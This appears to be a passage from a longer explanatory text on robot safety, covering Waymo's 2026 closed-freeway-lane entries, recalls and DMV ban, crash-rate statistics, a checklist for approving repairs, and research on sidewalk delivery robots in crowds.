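Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November three cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed off with cones. This showed that the change hadn't solved the problem, but three days without an incident would have been very little evidence that it had.

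The California DMV barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the Waymo mentioned earlier that tried to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. It added that these incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions in May.

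Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November. If these dates are right, the three Burlingame cars are probably among the eight earlier cases, and the entries on 9 November were a separate event. The traffic break involved moving patrol cars rather than a coned-off lane, so it may have had a different cause.

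Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes on 19 November. The comparison with the June recall gives only a partial answer on whether the same fault had returned:

| | 26E035 (June) | 26E086 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 11, from 1 October to 9 November |
| Scene | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
| Stated cause | Wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognise the zone | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
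| Systems | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generations |

The November wording comes from Wilkins, who attributes it to the DMV but links it to the recall filing. Both descriptions mention recognition, so at least part of the stated cause is the same. The November description doesn't mention competing freeway hazards, although "failing to avoid" could include a ranking error. The problem also affected sixth-generation vehicles, so it wasn't confined to the system Waymo had recalled in June. We can't tell from the public descriptions whether the June repair was too narrow, a later release undid it, or the cars met a new kind of closure.

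Waymo could find out by replaying the autumn entries in a simulator with the May software, the late June software and the version each car was running. If all three drive into the lane, the June repair never covered that type of closure. If only the last one does, a later change probably caused the failure. If none does, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the road. The school-bus repair raised the same question of whether a familiar violation had a new cause.

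The counts also don't show whether the June repair reduced the risk. The rates were similar in the spring (13 entries in 38 days) and the autumn (11 in 40 days), but the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. Engadget reports that Waymo expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. Neither Wilkins nor Rivers mentions any entries between the return on 25 June and 1 October. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 27 in those 98 days, so if there were none, chance alone can't explain it. The cars may have met fewer closures in the summer, or a software release in the autumn may have made entries more likely. Someone who judged the repair at the end of September by incident counts alone would have concluded that it worked.

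Waymo responded to the ban by stopping freeway rides in all its US markets, but it still tests its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV says it will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. On 30 November, Rivers reported that freeway rides were still suspended and that Waymo had no final remedy.

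Waymo has stressed that none of the closed-lane entries caused a collision or an injury, and The Straits Times reports the same for the autumn cases. With the spring cases included, there were 24 entries without a collision. Even if all 24 were independent, the true chance of a collision could be as high as 12% per entry, which is far from reassuring when a car could hit people standing in the road. The evidence is weaker still because several cars entered on the same nights or at the same site.

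### Fewer serious crashes overall

Waymo also says its cars are much safer than human drivers. In June 2026 the company claimed on its safety page that they had 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. By November, Potter reports, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury over the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel.

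The method behind such a figure is a comparison of two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles).

The human crash rate is harder to measure. Drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so comparisons are more reliable for serious ones. The human miles should also come from similar streets in the same cities, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets do. A comparison based mostly on city streets can't show how safe Waymo's freeway service is, which opened to the public only in November 2025.

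Serious crashes are so rare that luck also affects the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles, or 40 over 200 million miles. A robotaxi fleet that had two over the same distance would have 95% fewer, but a count of two is so uncertain that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. Any reduction in that range would be a large improvement, but the difference between 92% and 95% would be too small to distinguish from chance.

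Independent evidence supports part of the claim. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled over the previous year as the company added vehicles. The analysis doesn't test the comparison with human drivers. An outside check of the 95% figure would have to recalculate the human crash rate from crash and mileage records, without relying on the company's choices.

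Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, it doesn't conflict with the freeway record. Crash counts don't include blocked ambulances or entries into closed lanes that hit nobody. A scene can also be so rare that it barely affects the average. The earlier fleet covers 600,000 miles a day, or 24 million miles in the 40 days of the autumn entries. At the invented human rate and with 95% fewer serious crashes, it would average 0.24 serious crashes in that time. If each of the 11 entries had a one-in-20 chance of ending in a serious crash, the average would rise from 0.24 to 0.79, and the fleet would still have 84% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Over a year, though, it would have about five serious crashes in closed lanes, where the people at risk are mostly road workers who did not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

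A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi for a trip across town should therefore care mostly about the overall crash rate, while a road crew should care about how the cars behave around cones. The DMV's order addresses both concerns by barring the cars from freeways and letting the rest of the service continue. One objection is that some trips will now go to human drivers, who crash more often. That harm may be real, but nobody can estimate it without crash rates for freeways alone, and Waymo can shorten the ban by showing that its cars stay out of closures.

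### A checklist for judging a repair

Someone who has to approve a repaired robot can put these demands to its developer. The freeway closures serve as the example.

1. Reproduce the failure. The old software should drive into the closure in the test, in the same way as on the road, and the new software should not. If the old version passes, the test can't show that the repair did anything, and the simulator's realism is the first thing to check. The developer should do this for every known entry, since the Phoenix and Bay Area cases may have had different causes.

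2. Test variations. The set should cover every pair of settings, and every combination of the factors that the log implicates. It should include closures that the engineers who wrote the repair have never worked with. The developer should report how many different sites the tests used as well as the number of runs.

3. Test for side effects. A car that gives construction zones more weight may brake hard on a fast road for three cones that a truck dropped on the shoulder. Old and new software should therefore run the same scenes, including ordinary driving and earlier failures such as flooded roads and school buses. If the old version fails 40 of 400 scenes and the new one fails 12, the total looks excellent. But the new version may have repaired 32 scenes and broken four that used to work, and those four need an explanation before release.

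4. Release in stages. At the invented rates, 40 cars meet about 120 work zones a day and reach 300 encounters in two and a half days, although many of those will be at the same sites, so the stage should last longer than that. For a rarer scene this step gives almost no protection. Even if ambulances cluster at rainy closures, 40 cars would need about seven years to meet 300 of them, so the evidence has to come from simulation and the test track.

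5. Set the withdrawal trigger in advance. The developer should write down which events would take the cars off the road, over what period, and who makes the decision. For entries into lanes with workers present, one may be enough. For a milder failure the limit can allow for chance: if the company accepts an average of one a month, four in a month would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. In May, Waymo took its cars off the freeways the day after seven entries. In the autumn, it responded to eight entries over five weeks with a software change and kept driving. A rule set in June that two entries within 30 days would end freeway service would have stopped the cars before the three entries on 9 November.

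## Applying the steps to sidewalk robots

A delivery robot needs the same work as a robotaxi, from diagnosing failures to testing repairs, but its size changes the details. Most of the research below uses a wheeled robot from the delivery company Coco Robotics, with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, about a brisk walk. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, with half a second's delay and gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 1.3 metres. It can also use slower software. A runtime monitor that takes two seconds per check is nearly useless in a car at 30 mph, which travels 27 metres in that time, but the robot covers only 3 metres and can stop before the check finishes.

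A sidewalk robot's job is harder in other ways. It often has only one camera and a GPS receiver that may be off by several metres. Sidewalks have no lanes and no firm rule about which side to pass on. If the robot misses the ramp at the end of a crosswalk, it stays in the road because it can't climb the kerb. When a sidewalk is closed, the robot may have to go through traffic to get past.

Stopping nearly always protects the robot, but it can trap other people. Suppose a sidewalk is 1.8 metres wide and the robot is 0.6 metres wide. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 0.6 metres on each side, too little for a wheelchair, which needs roughly 0.9. If it stops against one edge, it leaves 1.2 metres and the wheelchair gets through. So the fallback has to specify where the robot stops, and it should exclude ramps, doorways and the space in front of fire hydrants.

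Robotaxi operators file federal recall reports because their cars are motor vehicles. Sidewalk robots generally fall outside those rules, so there is no equivalent federal record of how they behave at fires, parades or closed sidewalks. A city or buyer has to ask the operator for that information, including every time a robot stood near an active emergency vehicle, how long it blocked the way and who moved it. The research below can't replace those details because it comes from simulators and supervised trials. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, also led all four main studies, two of them with co-authors from Coco, so the results are not independent of one another.

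### Streets built from tourist videos

Sidewalk robots are slow at collecting rare scenes. One that drives at 1.2 metres per second for ten hours covers about 27 miles, compared with the 150 miles a day assumed earlier for a robotaxi. But tourists have already filmed a great many sidewalks. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanVerse*, turned 32 three-minute clips of city tours on YouTube, from 24 countries, into simulated streets:

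1. An AI model lists the kinds of object in view. Other software estimates the camera's position and the distance to each point, and outlines each object.
2. The software merges the views into a three-dimensional layout.
3. For each object, it picks five similar models from a library of 102,444. This gives five versions of every street, with the same layout but different-looking objects.
4. The simulator adds sky, ground textures, weight and friction.

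The 32 clips produced 160 streets. In a test on 45 recordings with known layouts, objects ended up an average of 1.4 metres from their true positions. This error hardly matters for training, because a street with a misplaced bin is still plausible, but it would matter to an engineer rebuilding a particular failure, since 1.4 metres is most of the width of many sidewalks.

The researchers trained a policy in these streets by reinforcement learning, using only camera images and the direction and distance of the goal. They tested it in ten streets designed by artists, then on 16 real routes averaging 24.6 metres, with three runs on each.

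| Policy | Success in artists' streets | Success on real routes (wheeled robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in UrbanVerse | 41.9% | 77.1% |
| Same method, streets generated by fixed rules | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Same method, trained on the artists' streets themselves | 26.5% | Not tested |
| MBRA | 35.6% | Not tested |
| CityWalker | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| S2E | Under 35.6% | 47.9% |
| NoMaD | Not tested | 33.3% |

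The last four are navigation models from earlier research. The gap between 41.9% and 9.1% is the best evidence for the method, because the two policies differ mainly in the streets they trained on. The policy trained on the test streets did worse when its routes changed, which suggests it had memorised the original routes. But the UrbanVerse policy also had a worse collision score than MBRA in the artists' streets (35.5 against 25.6), so it reached more goals partly by taking more risks.

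Liu and colleagues also sent the robot on a 337-metre trip through public streets, with GPS waypoints every 10 metres. It reached the goal without a collision, and a human operator intervened twice. The trip shows that such a journey is possible, but two interventions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one intervention in about 1,400 metres to one in 47. On a two-kilometre delivery, that would be between one and 43 interventions, assuming that the test route was typical.

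The method doesn't supply crowds well. To protect privacy, the researchers removed video frames with recognisable faces. They also removed clips that the software couldn't reconstruct, such as very dark ones, so they would probably have discarded footage of a parade at dusk. A separate program supplies the simulated pedestrians and steers each one around obstacles, so the crowd's behaviour doesn't come from the videos.

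### Nine policies among pedestrians

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SidewalkBench*, built a common test for sidewalk policies. It has 100 computer-generated districts, each two kilometres square, and 11 real places that the team scanned with lidar and cameras. There are three kinds of test:

- 330 short routes of 10 to 20 metres without pedestrians, on straight sidewalks, curves and crosswalks;
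- 800 encounters with pedestrians, 100 for each of eight behaviours;
- 105 long routes of more than 100 metres, 36.5 kilometres in total, on which a robot that fails returns to the route and continues.

Five of the nine policies were trained on general navigation data. The other four were trained on 50 to 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving by remote operators. The one trained on 1,000 hours was OpenPilot, a small network from a driver-assistance product that the researchers retrained for sidewalks.

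| Situation | Average success, nine policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 38.5% | 81.8% (OpenPilot) |
| One person standing in the way | 32.3% | 83.0% (OpenPilot) |
| Group talking | 17.2% | 48.2% (OpenPilot) |
| Queue across the sidewalk | 12.3% | 35.0% (OpenPilot) |
| Person walking straight at the robot | 17.4% | 43.8% (S2E) |
| Person crossing its path | 19.8% | 65.2% (MIMIC) |
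| Person overtaking | 43.2% | 95.2% (OpenPilot) |
| People on a crosswalk | 3.8% | 13.6% (FlowPilot) |
| Person gesturing "stop" | 1.7% | 11.6% (CityWalker) |

Driving between the members of a group or queue counted as a failure. The highest score for gestures probably overstates CityWalker's ability. A robot passed if it stopped within three metres of the person. CityWalker may have stalled there by luck, since it rarely reached the end of even an empty sidewalk (2.0%).

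The general policies may be better than their scores here. The researchers withheld the true destination so that no policy had an advantage, but CityWalker, which succeeded in 29.2% of UrbanVerse's artist-made tests, is normally given a destination. The simulator also waited for each policy to finish computing, which favours slow policies.

On the long routes, OpenPilot did best, with 0.68 failures per 100 metres at an average of 1.19 metres per second. A failure meant that the robot collided with something, left the sidewalk or froze. At that rate, a typical two-kilometre food delivery would need 13.6 human takeovers, about one for every two minutes of driving. If each takeover lasted a minute, a robot would need an operator for a third of the time, and one person could oversee at most three robots.

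As OpenPilot's sidewalk training data grew from 10 hours to 1,000, its failures fell from 7.57 to 0.68 per 100 metres, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.52), where N is the number of hours. This is much faster than the improvement in Mobileye's argument against collecting more of everything, where the exponent is 0.1. If the trend continued, reaching one failure per delivery would require about 150,000 hours of data, and reaching one per 100 deliveries would require about a billion hours. Extrapolating this far is speculative, but it suggests that ordinary recordings alone won't be enough.

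The scores for particular situations support the same conclusion. With 1,000 hours of data, OpenPilot never succeeded on a crosswalk with pedestrians and responded correctly to only 3.8% of stop gestures. Liu and colleagues then gave FlowPilot simulated practice in these two situations, with a planning program demonstrating the right movement. Its success rose from 13.6% to 69.0% on crosswalks and from 0% to 49.0% with gestures. On real streets, it rose from 0% to 40% on crosswalks and from 0% to 50% with gestures. The real trials were few, and FlowPilot still failed to respond correctly to half the stop gestures, but targeted practice led to higher success rates than a large amount of general data had.

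### Practising recovery

Errors compound in sidewalk robots trained by imitation, as they do in cars, but the robots have a smaller margin because a drift of half a metre can put a wheel over the kerb. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called MIMIC. They started with 50 hours of driving by Coco's remote operators and generated examples of the mistakes that this data lacked.

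As in the recovery training described earlier for cars, the policy gets camera views from shifted positions and learns to steer back. To produce these views, the software estimates the distance to every point in a clip's images and builds a coloured three-dimensional model of the scene. It shifts the recorded path by

Δ(τ) = α · sin(πτ / T),

where τ is the time since the start of the clip, T its length and α the largest shift. The shift grows from zero and shrinks back to zero, so the path drifts away from the original and then rejoins it. A second program changes the lighting in the images.

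On test clips with artificial drift, adding the recovery examples cut the error in the predicted position one second ahead from 0.91 to 0.65 metres. The error eight seconds ahead fell only from 9.1 to 8.6 metres, so the examples helped mainly with immediate corrections.

He and his colleagues then drove a real robot along routes of 20, 20, 50 and 400 metres, by day and by night. A pedestrian crossed its path twice on each route.

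| Policy | Reached goal | Avoided the pedestrian | Interventions on the 400-metre task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 55% | 18% | 19 |
| CityWalker, retrained on the same recordings | 70% | 29% | 11 |
| MIMIC | 90% | 76% | 4 |

MIMIC also has a different network design, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the recovery examples. With a 76% success rate, the robot still failed to avoid the pedestrian in about one crossing in four. The result may not extend to other encounters. In SidewalkBench, MIMIC handled 65.2% of people who crossed its path but only 2.6% of those who walked straight towards it, as people in a procession do.

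### Learning from an operator's interventions

Operators who supervise delivery robots already produce useful training data when they take over from a robot that is about to do something wrong. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these takeovers to improve FlowPilot, which they had first trained on 300 hours of driving from 281 robots.

Each intervention gives a pair of movements for the same situation s. One is the operator's correction, x⁺, and the other is what the policy was about to do, x⁻. A standard way to learn from such a pair is to minimise

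−log σ(β · [log π(x⁺|s) − log π(x⁻|s)]),

where π is the probability the policy gives to a movement, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 1, and a policy gives a probability of 0.6 to squeezing between two people and 0.2 to waiting. The operator makes it wait, and the loss is 1.39. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.29.

FlowPilot applies this formula to its choice among typical path shapes. Training also pulls the detailed path towards the operator's, but doesn't push it directly away from the rejected one, because that could spoil good paths nearby. A penalty keeps the policy close to its original version. In simulation, training on interventions raised the policy's success rate from 42% to 55%, but training without the penalty lowered it to 29%.

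For the real-world tests, the team collected about 13,000 frames of interventions, or 11 minutes at 20 frames a second. Over 16 routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, interventions per kilometre fell by 52%, and the share of the distance under human control fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. That is a large improvement from 11 minutes of data. However, the method learns only from mistakes an operator notices. If nobody watching the video sees the wheelchair user stuck behind the robot, the blockage never enters the training data.

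### One policy for many robots

He and colleagues describe a "generalization-precision dilemma". Data from many robots and cities helps a policy handle new streets, but may make its movements less exact on any one robot, because cameras and motors differ slightly. For example, if a robot's camera points 2 degrees further left than the policy was trained for, the robot will miss the centre of a gap 10 metres away by 35 centimetres.

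The researchers tested the policy on a simulated robot with average properties (R0) and on two with altered cameras and handling (R1 and R2). They then trained it separately for each robot, using interventions from a planning program instead of a person.

| Robot | Success, before and after | Collisions, before and after | Left the sidewalk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 42%, 55% | 43%, 31% | 1%, 14% |
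| R1 | 29%, 44% | 64%, 43% | 7%, 13% |
| R2 | 24%, 35% | 21%, 49% | 1%, 16% |

After the extra training, success rose on all three robots, but so did departures from the sidewalk, and R2's collisions more than doubled. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have approved the change. Before the training, success, collisions and departures accounted for only 46% of R2's trials, so the robot evidently ran out of time in most of the others. Afterwards they accounted for all of its trials. The training apparently got R2 moving in trials where it would have stood still, and in many of those it hit something.

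These results show that a policy loses accuracy when the robot changes, but not that training on varied data caused the loss. A direct test would compare a policy trained on one robot with another trained on many, using the same amount of data. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that training first on mixed data improved their path predictions on sidewalks, so for now it makes sense to train on mixed data first and adjust the policy afterwards. Measuring each camera's angle and correcting for it may take less work than retraining, and it avoids testing a separate policy for every robot.

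### Conditions the tests leave out

| Test | Rain | Road works | Crowds | Emergency scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SidewalkBench | None reported | None reported | Groups, queues and walking pedestrians | None reported |
| UrbanVerse, artists' streets | None reported | An intersection under construction | Pedestrians, but no crowd test reported | None reported |
| UrbanVerse, real routes | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
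| MIMIC, real routes | None reported | None reported | One pedestrian, crossing twice | None reported |
| FlowPilot, real routes | None reported | None reported | Ordinary pedestrians | None reported |

The tests include some awkward scenes. UrbanVerse has fallen scooters and cars parked across the sidewalk, and the trials of MIMIC and FlowPilot included night driving. But none of the results shows how a robot would respond to a stretcher crew. A test of combination shift would need several of these conditions at once.

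### A parade in the rain

Suppose a delivery robot is halfway along a block in the rain when a parade turns the corner and comes towards it, filling the sidewalk. Drops on its only camera blur the image, and umbrellas hide the people underneath. Wet ground is another difficulty because He and colleagues warn that FlowPilot can misjudge shiny obstacles. The robot should not keep going, because even the best policy in SidewalkBench handled a single person walking straight at it less than half the time.

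| Response | Works if | Makes matters worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Wait where it is | People can pass on both sides | It stands in the middle and blocks a wheelchair or stretcher |
| Turn back | The crowd is still thin and the last corner is close | People behind it have nowhere to go |
| Move to the building edge | There is a free stretch of wall without a door | Spectators are sheltering there under the awnings |
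| Call an operator | The robot has a signal and someone is free | Every robot on the route calls at once |

If people in the robot's path walk at 1.4 metres per second and are spaced two metres apart, 42 a minute have to walk around the robot when it stands still. If it drives against the crowd at 1.2 metres per second, the number rises to 78. If it turns round and drives with the crowd at the same speed, only six people a minute have to overtake it.

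Going back therefore disturbs people least once the robot is facing the right way, but turning around is slow. The robot in SidewalkBench rotates at no more than 0.65 radians per second, so a half-turn takes nearly five seconds. Three or four people reach it in that time, so it should turn around only before the parade arrives.

If the robot detects the parade 30 metres away, it has about 20 seconds after stopping before the parade reaches it. It should immediately call an operator, who may take longer than that to answer, and move to a clear stretch of wall while it waits. If the last corner is close and the way back is open, turning back is better, since a long parade could hold the robot for half an hour. If the crowd has already surrounded it, it should stay still and let people walk around it until a gap opens towards the wall.

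The operator sees the same blurred image, so steering the robot through the crowd remotely would be unwise. The operator is better suited to choosing where the robot should wait. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that follows written goals. On a campus, a small rover using this policy succeeded in 95% of attempts to follow a sidewalk or reach a statue, a tree or a car. An operator could give a robot like that the goal "go to the red wall" and let it steer itself, though the trials didn't test the policy in a crowd.

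A marcher may also collapse next to the waiting robot, and the ambulance crew will need space. The robot's wheels should unlock when someone pushes it firmly, so that one person can roll it aside without scanning a code or phoning the company. Moving a car this way is rarely practical.

The developer can test all this before a real parade. SidewalkBench's software can draw 50 pedestrians at more than 200 images a second, so it can simulate a crowd quickly, but its pedestrians follow simple rules and the developer would have to add umbrellas and a wet lens. The robot should pass only if it touches nobody, keeps doors and ramps clear, and leaves at least 0.9 metres for a wheelchair within 20 seconds of detecting the crowd. The developer can also stage the scene fairly cheaply with volunteers, umbrellas and a garden hose in an empty car park. Sixty runs without a failure, with the people and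 the layout changed each time, would indicate a failure rate below about 5% for parades of that kind, if the runs are independent.
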